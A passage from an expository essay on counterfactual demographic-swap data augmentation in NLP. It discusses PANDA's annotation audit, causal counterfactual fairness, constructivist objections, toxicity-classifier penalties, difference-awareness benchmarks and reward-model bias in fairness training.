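where named entities are names of people, places and organisations, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are adjustable weights. With both weights at 1, a snippet of 20 words with one name and three listed terms scores 0.2. Workers could discard a high-scoring snippet that turned out to have no demographic words. They had no way to recover a low-scoring one that described someone's age or race in words missing from the list.

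Although 524 crowdworkers took part, a smaller group made most of the judgements. Qian and colleagues picked 163 workers for good work, and these produced about 70% of the rewrites. Among the just over half of rewrites for which the worker's race is known, White workers wrote 73% and Black workers 4%. Some workers used "Blacks" as a noun, against the advice of the National Association of Black Journalists. Qian and colleagues warn that workers may overlook things outside their own experience, though the researchers noticed few problems when workers wrote about groups other than their own.

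When several workers rewrote the same text, they agreed on about 95% of the words. This figure overstates their agreement, because most words in a rewrite don't change. Only 74% of the complete rewrites were identical. Both figures measure agreement on how to rewrite a passage once someone has chosen the word, not on which words are demographic.

In the audit, four experts checked 300 snippets, two to a snippet. In 56 of them (18.7%), at least one expert found that a worker had marked the wrong word. Some of these words referred to the wrong demographic axis, like "Australian", and others referred to no person at all, like "questions", which one worker had marked as a gender word.

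However, the two experts agreed on only 88% of the snippets. They disagreed about 36, which leaves 20 (6.7%) in which both saw an error of this kind. Qian and colleagues say that the workers who did the rewriting usually caught these mistakes and that only a few reached the finished dataset. But the 300 snippets came from the finished dataset, and even 6.7% would mean about 6,600 snippets across PANDA. Not all of these are bad rewrites, since a sensible worker may have left the text alone.

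The audit can reveal words that workers marked by mistake, but it wasn't designed to count the demographic words they overlooked. The 36 disagreements show that experts need a definition too.

The table lists the usual treatment of each class of word when the aim is to break associations, with the main objection to it.

| Class | Example | Usual treatment | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped colours | pink | Keep | A model can still use the colour as a hint of gender |
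| Colours that also name a race | black, white | Change only when they describe people | Programs confuse the two senses, and people can't read a whole corpus |
| Titles that specify a gender | policewoman | Change | Many have no exact counterpart |
| Titles that don't | surgeon, manager | Keep | Some lists still pair them with a female form and so treat them as male |
| Titles with gendered endings | ingeniero | Change the ending, keep the occupation | Every word that agrees with the title must change too |
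| Nationalities | Australian | Keep when the axis is race | Annotators often read them as races |
| Ages in figures | eleven years old | Change | Dates and family relations may no longer fit |
| Stages of life | retired | Keep | The result can be improbable |
| Pregnancy and body words | pregnant, uterus | Keep, or leave the passage out | Keeping them weakens links that have a biological basis |
| Set phrases about race | white trash | Protect the whole phrase | No list of phrases is complete, and existing insults stay |

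## Can a group be separated from its correlates at all?

Changing "she is a surgeon" to "he is a surgeon" is meant to change a person's gender and nothing else about them. But gender influences which jobs people train for, and some philosophers argue that expectations about jobs are part of what gender is. If so, it isn't obvious what the swap compares.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. To work out what would have happened, they use a causal model, which is a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes. Let *A* be the protected attribute (such as gender), *X* the person's other observed attributes, *U* the background factors that nothing else in the model causes, and *Ŷ* the prediction. Writing *Ŷ*(*A*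 ← *a*) for the prediction when *A* is set to *a*, the definition requires

P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every outcome *y* and every other value *a′*.

The modeller first estimates the person's background factors from what is known about the person, then sets the attribute to its new value, and finally recalculates everything that depends on it. Changing someone's gender in the model therefore also changes whatever gender causes, which may include their occupation.

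Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges extra for red cars then overcharges people of that race, even if it never asks about race. Changing the race on an application but leaving the car red wouldn't reveal the problem, because the car's colour is how race affects the price.

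A prediction is sure to be fair in this sense if it uses only information that the protected attribute doesn't influence. A job application could contain very little such information, since gender may influence a person's education, career and hobbies.

### One job application, two comparisons

Suppose Anna applies to run a hospital department, and her application says "She is a nurse". A hypothetical model gives nurses 40 points and surgeons 60, and adds 5 points for men, so Anna scores 40. If a tester changes "she" to "he", the score rises to 45. The 5-point difference is the direct effect of gender, meaning its effect on the score when the occupation stays the same.

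The total effect also includes the influence of gender on occupation, so estimating it requires a causal model of how people become surgeons. Suppose everyone has a level of opportunity between 0 and 10, with all levels equally likely. A man becomes a surgeon if his level is at least 4, but a woman faces more obstacles and needs at least 7. Everyone else becomes a nurse.

Anna is a woman and a nurse, so her level must be below 7. As a man with the same level, she would have become a surgeon if that level was 4 or more. The probability of that is 3/7, so her expected score as a man is 45 + 20 × 3/7, or 53.6.

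| What changes | Resulting text | Expected score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She is a nurse | 40 | – |
| The pronoun | He is a nurse | 45 | 5 |
| Gender and whatever it causes | He is a nurse (probability 4/7) or a surgeon (3/7) | 53.6 | 13.6 |

If the developer removed the 5-point bonus for men, the model would pass every pronoun swap. But Anna's score would still be 8.6 points below what she could have expected as a man, so the model wouldn't be counterfactually fair.

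The direct effect is still worth measuring. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines it for hiring as the expected change in how many men get jobs if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's, with qualifications unchanged. It presents this as a translation of a legal test for sex discrimination. The test concerns only how the employer uses an applicant's gender and excludes obstacles the applicant met earlier in life.

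Researchers use the name "counterfactual fairness" for both comparisons. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it as keeping all non-protected attributes constant, which is the direct comparison. *Counterfactual fairness* (2020), which shares its main title with the 2017 paper, deliberately restricts the term to direct effects. Demir and colleagues also start from the 2017 idea, but their pairs of prompts make the direct comparison.

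Researchers can measure both effects in a language model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) changes a person's sex in model-generated descriptions of people and measures the effect on income. For the direct effect, it keeps the other attributes that come before income in the text. For the total effect, it lets the attributes between sex and income change too. The results describe causal relationships between sex and income in the model's output, which may differ from those in society.

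For training, the more realistic counterfactual would preserve the association between gender and occupation that the intervention is meant to remove. Among 100 women and 100 men from the invented model of careers, an average of 30 women and 60 men are surgeons, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5 between being a man and being a surgeon. If each person is copied with the other gender and a recalculated occupation, the new men include 60 surgeons and the new women 30, so the odds ratio stays at 3.5. Adding copies in which only the pronoun changes lowers it to 1. A trainer who wants to break the association should therefore use the less realistic copies.

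### Which influences are acceptable?

Anna's lower score isn't necessarily unfair. If the job involves operating on patients, the hospital has good reason to prefer surgeons, even if gender influenced who became one. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. It calls a variable a "proxy" if the attribute influences it and people think the variable should not affect the decision. Its examples include names and the languages someone speaks at home.

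The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but 35% of female applicants did. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women more often applied to departments with fewer places per applicant. If the choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap isn't evidence of discrimination. Someone who thinks women were steered away from the less competitive departments may not accept that conclusion.

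Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes to variables that nobody has classified as proxies or resolving variables. A sceptic objects to any influence of the protected attribute on the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone with a "benevolent" view accepts any influence unless it passes through a proxy. The choice matters a lot for text because nobody will classify every word in an application.

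Whether a word is a proxy in this sense depends on the decision. "Surgeon" is a proxy word in the linguistic sense, but the occupation it names is a resolving variable in an application for a surgical post. In an application for car insurance, it might be a proxy in both senses, as "pink" would be in almost any decision. A pronoun swap leaves all these words unchanged, so a tester who takes a passing result as proof of fairness is treating them all as resolving variables.

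Deleting a proxy doesn't always remove its influence, because the proxy may already have affected other variables. Suppose everyone with a certain name has one year less work experience because of prejudiced employers. A model that doesn't use the name but gives higher scores for more experience would still put these people at a disadvantage. Let *X* be years of experience, *P* be 1 for people with the name and 0 for others, and *β* be the effect of the name on experience. In a linear model like this one, Kilbertus and colleagues remove the influence by basing the score on *X* − *βP*. Here *β* is −1, so the correction adds the lost year back, but it requires the name as an input.

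According to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), modellers and stakeholders must make "deliberate judgment calls" about which variables are proxies and which are resolving. For a hiring model, the stakeholders would presumably include applicants as well as the employer. Data alone can't settle the matter. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal models can produce exactly the same statistics, even though only one of them contains discrimination that no resolving variable explains.

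Even people who use the same data may therefore disagree about whether a decision is fair. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two causal models, one of which leaves out the direct link from gender to the outcome. At one decision threshold, the counterfactual gender gap was −0.150 with the link and +0.037 without it. Choosing between such models on grounds of fairness is a normative judgement that can't be settled by calculation.

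### The constructivist objection

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject the assumption behind the argument so far, that gender is separate from its effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument begins with a requirement of causal models called modularity. It must be possible, at least in principle, to change one causal mechanism without changing the others. A thrown rock and a broken window are distinct things, and one causes the other. But August doesn't cause summer in the Northern Hemisphere, because being in summer is part of what August is there. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this kind of relation constitutive.

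They apply the distinction to religion first. Belief in the resurrection, attendance at Mass and views of the Pope help make Catholicism what it is, yet a researcher might try to hold them constant while measuring the effect of being Catholic. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain Catholic, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer refer to the same kind of group.

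Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works in the same way. In their view, the fact that people see maths as a male subject is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. The usual diagram of the Berkeley case instead has an arrow from an applicant's sex to their choice of department, as though sex were a bodily trait that happened to affect that choice.

They support this with a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but does not commit the distinctive wrong of sex discrimination, because attached earlobes mean nothing in society. If people with attached earlobes were generally steered away from maths and towards the humanities, rejecting them would be part of a wider pattern, and it would be discrimination in the familiar sense. A causal model that separates sex from the wider pattern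 therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

This objection is easy to confuse with a more practical one. Some statisticians say that race and gender can't be causes because no experimenter can assign them to people. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives the usual reply that nobody can move the moon either, but its gravity still causes the tides. That doesn't answer the constructivists. Kohler-Hausmann had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the practical difficulty of changing someone's race isn't the problem with the causal model of discrimination.

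However, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't give a general way to tell which features constitute a group and which are only effects of belonging to it. So someone could accept that gender is partly social and still doubt that every stereotyped job or colour is part of it.

### What the objection means for "surgeon" and "pink"

The contradiction test from earlier still works, because "The surgeon is a woman" describes a possible person, just as there are Catholics who never go to Mass. The constructivist claim is about what being a woman involves in a particular society, which a dictionary definition doesn't cover.

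But the objection does affect what a swap compares. If people expect surgeons to be men, changing "he is a surgeon" to "she is a surgeon" changes both the person's gender and whether they meet expectations for it. Similarly, a pink coat attracts little notice on a woman but may look like a statement on a man, so readers can infer something different from the same word.

A tester can partly separate these two changes by trying jobs with opposite stereotypes. Suppose a model gives these invented scores.

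| | Surgeon | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| He | 70 | 65 |
| She | 65 | 70 |

Someone who tested only surgeons would report a bias against women. Across both jobs, the model favours neither gender overall but penalises people whose job is unusual for their gender. Changing the occupation along with the pronoun wouldn't help, because the two applicants would then have different qualifications.

The objection is much weaker against training on swapped text. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want a world in which maths is no longer a male subject. A corpus in which "surgeon" appears as often with "she" as with "he" resembles that world in one respect. If expectations about surgeons are part of gender, swapping the text changes what the model learns about gender, as the trainer intends. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't discuss this kind of training, but their argument gives no obvious reason to change "surgeon" as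 well.

### Is it enough to change the wording?

One reply is that editing a text doesn't require a theory of gender. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) considers only "a narrow class of counterfactuals", in which one identity word replaces another, so that "Some people are gay" becomes "Some people are straight". The edit is perfectly modular because a computer can replace one word without changing the rest of the text. The paper acknowledges that texts can refer to groups in more complex ways and that such a test will find only some of the problems.

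This works as long as the conclusion is equally narrow. A tester can establish that a model scores a text lower with "she" than with "he". *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the same restriction to hiring software, where a changed decision shows influence within the model but not causation in the real world.

It is harder to conclude from this that the model is biased against women. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist who visits a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without, and records whether they scream. She could study reactions to hats and warts, but that is "just a different study" from one about witches. To study reactions to witches, she has to know what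 these people think a witch is.

The hat may also change how they see everything else, so that a woman talking to herself and waving a branch looks like a witch casting a spell with a wand. In the same way, "she" may change how a model interprets "surgeon", even though the word hasn't changed.

The gap between a word and a group matters in practice, because the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested usually failed to infer from a name that a user was Black. A test with those names measures the effect of the names, and attributing that effect to race requires further argument. Pronouns are a much clearer sign of gender, so the reply is more convincing for gender.

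Other researchers have noted the objection without answering it. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) mentions that social scientists doubt the idea of counterfactual fairness itself, but proceeds with it because prejudice against minorities is a serious problem. The seriousness of prejudice is a good reason to want a test, but it doesn't show what the test measures.

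### Varying a signal instead of the group

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, offers a more developed reply. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The experiment changed a signal of race, not anyone's race, by replacing a name that a Black applicant might have with one that the applicant might have had if white.

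Weinberger compares this with the art market. Buyers pay more for an original painting than for a forgery, even if the two look almost identical. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to see what happens to the price, but can list an original as a forgery. The value of authenticity is a social convention, but being authentic is still different from being labelled authentic. Similarly, race can be a social status without being identical to the names and other signs people use to recognise it.

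The signal has to be reliable outside the experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people about the names and left out some disproportionately African American ones, such as Jerome, that respondents didn't recognise as such. Experimenters also have to be able to vary the signal separately from others, and Weinberger accepts that they often can't. In Kohler-Hausmann's example of a hiring test, a man and a woman come to the interview in the same dress, but the dress signals something very different when the man wears it.

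A theatrical experiment had the same difficulty. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had the real one, partly because he smiled so much. This doesn't necessarily mean that Clinton hadn't suffered from sexism, because people judge a smile differently on a man and on a woman. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, but once a tester starts making such adjustments, it is hard to know where to stop.

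Weinberger concludes that the method works best for specific questions in well-defined settings and stops making sense when the list of signals becomes open-ended. By that standard, swapping the pronoun in "She is a surgeon" is a fairly clean test. Swapping pronouns in a long biography is a worse one, because the change may also alter the impression given by the person's clothes, hobbies and career. Weinberger also warns against abandoning causal tests. If nobody could distinguish changing an applicant's race from changing everything about them, nobody could tell racial discrimination from personal dislike.

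In a related proposal from 2011, Greiner and Rubin treat the employer's perception of race as the cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that a perception of race may include assumptions about a person's income or criminal record. Researchers who hold these assumptions constant may remove part of what they set out to measure. If they do so because they think only some assumptions are discriminatory, they rely on a view of what counts as fair treatment and should state it.

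### Can an inseparable group still be a cause?

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think Weinberger concedes too little to the constructivists. If names, education and social position are only signals of race, race itself seems to consist of little more than appearance and ancestry. They prefer a model in which such features can be part of race and race can still cause unequal treatment.

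Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, the object's being crimson caused the peck, and so did its being red. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its shade. Red is a more general description of the same colour, not an extra property alongside crimson, and the two belong in separate causal models at different levels of detail. Race could likewise be a general description of many features and inseparable from them.

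This removes the logical obstacle, but only if different ways of changing the detailed features have roughly the same effect. The bird must respond the same way to crimson and scarlet. For race, Mossé and colleagues note that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard". If so, there may be no single effect of race to report. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues led to conflicting conclusions, which suggests that language models often don't meet this condition.

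The researcher must also decide what to hold fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man fired for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Anyone changing the gender in "she saw her husband" faces the same choice. PANDA's rule produces "he saw his husband", which matches the majority's comparison, while "he saw his wife" matches the dissenters'.

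Mossé and colleagues argue that a researcher can hold a feature fixed without assuming it is separate from the group. For example, a researcher might send a man and a woman to interviews in skirts precisely because skirts are part of gender, to test whether employers treat a gender-nonconforming man as well as a conforming woman. The comparison is relevant if the two deserve equal treatment.

This seems to be the best defence of keeping "surgeon" in a test. It requires only the moral premise that male and female surgeons with the same record deserve the same treatment, which few people would dispute. It holds whether or not gender and occupation are separable. But a good result covers only that comparison. A model might treat male and female surgeons identically and still put Anna at a disadvantage, because the obstacles that kept her out of surgery don't appear in the text.

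## Which associations should not be broken?

Leaving "surgeon" unchanged makes sense if the aim is to break the link between surgeons and men, but swapping pronouns breaks other links in the same way. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about pregnant patients, 990 with "she" and 10 with "he" (invented figures). Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 1,000 sentences with "she" and 1,000 with "he", so half of the pregnant patients in the text are men.

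Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens harmless associations along with stereotypes. They chose this as a starting point because deciding which associations are harmful is often subjective and can require training or lived experience. They would like to see methods that weaken only the harmful ones.

### All associations, or only some?

Trainers who weaken every association don't have to list the harmful ones and risk missing some. They also don't have to decide whether the link between nurses and women is a stereotype or a fair description of the workforce. FairBERTa did about as well as RoBERTa on ordinary language tasks, so the method seemed to do little harm to performance. But those tasks seldom depend on facts about sex or race, so a model could probably lose some of those facts and still score well.

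The case for selecting is that some associations are true and people rely on them. Keeping them is easy in principle, because the proof about balanced corpora applies to each context separately. A trainer can duplicate the sentences about pregnancy unchanged and swap the pronouns in the rest. "Pregnant" then keeps its link with "she", while "surgeon" becomes almost independent of gender. (A sentence about a pregnant surgeon would stay as it is.)

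Swapping the gender in "She is a surgeon" produces a sentence that could describe another person, but swapping it in "Women are underrepresented among surgeons" produces a false claim about a group. Exempting all claims about groups would avoid such falsehoods, but it would also exempt "women like shopping", the example Qian and colleagues use to introduce their method. To exempt the first claim and not the second, a trainer has to judge which claims are true.

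Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that although an association between women and shopping may seem harmful, a model needs to know about it to recognise the stereotype.

### Real people and real bodies

One passage in PANDA says that social convention required Queen Victoria, as an unmarried young woman, to live with her mother. The rewrite replaces her with King Victor, an unmarried young man bound by the same convention. The change does little harm in a reading test, because the question changes along with the passage. But a language model trained on such text learns about a king who never existed.

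Changes of fact are common in PANDA. In the audit of 300 snippets, at least one of the two experts saw a factual change in 134 snippets (44.7%), and both did in 56 (18.7%). Qian and colleagues consider many of these changes harmless and welcome invented histories for research, such as one in which the first person on the moon was non-binary. They advise against using the method for tasks such as detecting misinformation, and suggest adding software that recognises known people and leaves references to them unchanged.

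That exemption would be narrower than the one Lu and colleagues use, which covers anyone with a name, so it should weaken the swap less.

Facts about the body raise a similar problem. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) lists facts about sex that bias reduction should preserve in a model, for example that a mother gives birth to her child. *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (2024) measures the percentage of such common knowledge that survives. This kind of test would be useful alongside the usual bias scores for swapped text, because a model that had lost the link between women and pregnancy could still do well on those scores.

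### When the swap changes the right answer

In the earlier example of John's aunt and uncle, the correct label changes because the method changes only one person. Demir and colleagues preserve the contrast by exchanging all gendered words at once. But their rules don't change names, so "John saw his aunt" would become "John saw her uncle".

Swapping words doesn't help when the label depends on which group a text attacks. Qian and colleagues note that some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on minoritised groups, while others cover any group in a legally protected category. Under the first kind of definition, a hateful comment about women may no longer count as hateful when it is changed to be about men. The fairscore would still record a classifier's changed answer as bias.

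*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* gives the example of "That's so gay", which is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". It calls such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. The researchers trained classifiers on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three ways to make them less sensitive to identity words. They replaced the words with a single placeholder, added swapped copies with the same labels, or penalised the classifier during training for scoring a comment and its swapped version differently. The penalty is

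λ × average of |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)|,

where *g* is the classifier's raw score, *x′* is the swapped version of comment *x*, and λ sets the strength. The table shows the average difference in toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between short comments and their swapped versions. The last two columns give the scores of two harmless sentences.

| Method | Difference, harmless comments | Difference, toxic comments | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
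|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Placeholder | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Penalty (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The penalty works as intended on harmless comments, but on toxic ones, a difference near zero means that the classifier scores an insult and its harmless counterpart alike. Of the toxic comments that mentioned an identity, the classifier with the penalty missed 83 that the ordinary one caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterpart. The classifier with the penalty also corrected 20 of the ordinary one's mistakes, none of which involved an asymmetric counterpart.

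The researchers had tried to avoid this by applying a weaker penalty (λ = 1) only to harmless comments, which usually stay harmless whichever group they mention. The difference for toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, probably because the penalty made the classifier's internal representations of the identity words nearly identical, and the classifier uses those representations for every comment. Applying a penalty only to suitable training examples therefore doesn't guarantee that it will affect only similar cases.

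### When group words come to matter too much

Another kind of edited training data can have the opposite effect. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) studied small edits meant to change the label. An invented example is changing "Women can't drive", labelled sexist, to "Toddlers can't drive", labelled not sexist. The table shows how such data affected BERT on posts that mention women or other groups and on HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test cases.

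| Task and test | Harmless posts flagged: original data | With edited data | Harmful posts missed: original data | With edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

Sen and colleagues also tested a simpler classifier. Across the two classifiers, the edited data increased false alarms in seven of eight comparisons and reduced missed cases in all eight. Some of the extra false alarms may have occurred because the classifiers flagged more posts of every kind. But on HateCheck, false alarms were most frequent when the edits changed the group words. If "women" appears in the sexist version of a post but not in the other, a classifier can learn to treat the word as a sign of sexism. People who describe sexism they have experienced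 may then have their posts removed.

Demographic swaps keep the label, so they should teach a classifier to give group words less weight. Sen and colleagues' results are therefore only indirect evidence about PANDA. Qian and colleagues cite them as a warning that altered data can have unforeseen effects on hate speech detection, but note that the setting is slightly different.

### The case for recognising differences

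Wang and colleagues object more generally to defining fairness as identical treatment. A model that says the US military draft has historically applied equally to men and women is wrong, even though it treats both groups the same. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32, including the work of Qian and colleagues, reward models that ignore group differences.

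Their own suite contains eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer singles out a group in half of the questions and treats the groups alike in the other half.

| Benchmark | What the questions are about | Basis for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Which country has a larger share of some religion | Population data |
| Occupation | Which group is overrepresented in a US job | Labour statistics |
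| Law | When US law permits different treatment | Case law |
| Asylum | Which religious group has a better claim to US asylum | Data on persecution |
| Assumptions | Which of two assumptions is more harmful | The view that stereotyped ones are worse |
| Offensive phrases | Which of two phrases is more harmful | The same view |
| Affirmative action | Whether to increase a group's share of a job | The view that past discrimination needs correcting |
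| Cultural appropriation | For example, who should avoid wearing a war bonnet | The view that exploiting a culture is harmful |

The first four test facts, and the other four test values. Let *A* be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and *W* the number of the other 1,000 in which the model wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are then

difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

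contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *W*).

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that makes the right distinction whenever it should, but also distinguishes between groups whenever it shouldn't, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but no better on difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case, and sometimes reversed correct factual answers. For example, one model correctly said that women were overrepresented in a job, but said that neither gender was after being told to be unbiased. Telling models to take group differences seriously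 raised their difference awareness on the value questions, but generally lowered their contextual awareness, because they made distinctions where they shouldn't.

The factual half of the suite is the stronger evidence, because a low score on affirmative action may mean only that the model's answers reflect a different political view. Wang and colleagues invite users to choose the benchmarks whose values they accept. The suite leaves out medical reasons for treating groups differently, which are probably the least controversial reasons.

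Newer models still tend to treat groups alike by default, but they can often do better when they first consider whether group differences matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, decide this before answering each question. Across the ten models and four value benchmarks, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 cases. They conclude that the models have the ability but fall back on equal treatment as a simpler rule. However, giving a model the correct decision in the first step didn't always improve its final answer.

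Models can also treat group differences as relevant when they are not. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3-8B only whether a question required recognising group differences. The model answered yes to 88.6% of the questions, but yes was correct for only 50.2%. Training on examples with explanations improved its decisions but made some of its own explanations more harmful. In one case, the model correctly said that a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but added that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". Further training on safer explanations removed 72.6% of such cases.

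None of these experiments trained a model on swapped text, so they don't show that swapping reduces difference awareness. Swapping could plausibly do so if it also changes sentences that state facts about groups. A swapped corpus would contain "Men are underrepresented among surgeons" as often as the true statement about women. The occupation benchmark tests that kind of fact.

### Labelling when the group matters

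Demir and colleagues try to train a model to ignore race and gender only when they are irrelevant. They built their pairs of prompts by having a language model rewrite requests from four public sources to mention a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. A second model labelled the pairs according to a policy developed with domain experts.

| Label | Pairs | Example | Desired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
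| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions | The same advice and tone |
| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Different content |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either approach is acceptable |

Only 87 of the 1,144 pairs from a health dataset (7.6%) received the label "dependent", while 881 (77%) received the label "invariant". If the labels are right, most health questions don't depend on race or gender, and excluding all medical text from bias reduction would be excessive. But the labels are also value judgements, and Demir and colleagues say they don't want to present them as the truth.

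The experiments start with a model of 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scored 16 answers to each prompt, made the answers more helpful but also made the model's yes-or-no decisions, on matters such as loans, depend more on race and gender. Its written answers also differed more between groups in substance and tone.

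The reward model is part of the cause. Demir and colleagues gave it identical answers that contained no words for race or gender, and changed only the person in the prompt. It scored the white version higher 69.0% of the time and the male version higher 73.8% of the time. This constant preference doesn't affect training, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers slightly higher when they were written for the person in the prompt, and that teaches the language model to tailor its answers.

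### Comparing rewards for matched prompts

To counter this, Demir and colleagues compare the rewards for the two versions of an invariant prompt. The reward model may use a different scale for each prompt, so they can't directly compare the average reward for the woman's answers with the average for the man's. Their best-performing method therefore scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping the gendered words in one set.

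Suppose the average scores are as follows (the figures are invented).

| Prompt used for scoring | Answers written for the woman | Answers written for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's prompt | 8 | 7 |
| Man's prompt | 8.5 | 9 |

Under the woman's prompt, her own answers lead by 1 point. Under the man's prompt, his lead by 0.5. If the reward model added 2 points to everything under the man's prompt, both leads would stay the same. Let *x* and *x′* be the two prompts, *y* and *y′* the answers to them, *r* the reward, *τ* the word swap and E an average. The method tries to minimise

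½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, *τ*(*y′*))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x′*, *y′*)] − E[*r*(*x′*, *τ*(*y*))])².

In the example this is ½(1² + 0.5²), or 0.625. During training, an answer to the woman loses some credit if it does well only for her and gains some if it would also do well for a man. Harmless differences in wording carry no penalty as long as the rewards match.

Of the five training methods that Demir and colleagues compared, this one produced the most consistent written answers, as rated by three language-model judges. The judges' individual ratings agreed only moderately, but the comparisons average many answers. The method also kept most of the gain in helpfulness. It slowed the growth of bias, but the model still ended up more biased than it had been before reinforcement learning.

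A simpler method, which made the model's word-by-word predictions similar for both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly in written answers. When a white user asked how to save money, the model replied that race was irrelevant. When a Black user asked the same question, it recommended Black-led banks and churches and added doubtful statistics about Black savers. Multiple-choice tests, including those of Wang and colleagues, can miss such differences.

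Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the reward comparison only to invariant pairs. Judges rated the answers to dependent prompts about as highly as before reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary training made those answers worse. But the model answered fewer of Wang and colleagues' difference-required questions correctly than after ordinary training, and its yes-or-no decisions were just as biased. The reward comparison may have affected cases it wasn't meant for, as the penalty on toxicity classifiers did, but to a lesser extent.

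### What the word swap leaves out

The word swap in this method changes gendered words and "black" and "white", but leaves names and implicit cues unchanged. If an answer written for a Black user mentions Black-owned financial organisations and gives the National Urban League as an example, the swapped version calls the League white-owned. The reward model may then give the swapped version a low score because the advice suits only one group or because the swap has made it false, and the training can't distinguish these two causes.

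The prompts also state race and gender directly, and so does the main test of yes-or-no decisions. Tonneau and colleagues found that indicating race with a name and stating it directly can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The improvement may therefore not extend to users whose race or gender a model could only guess from a name.
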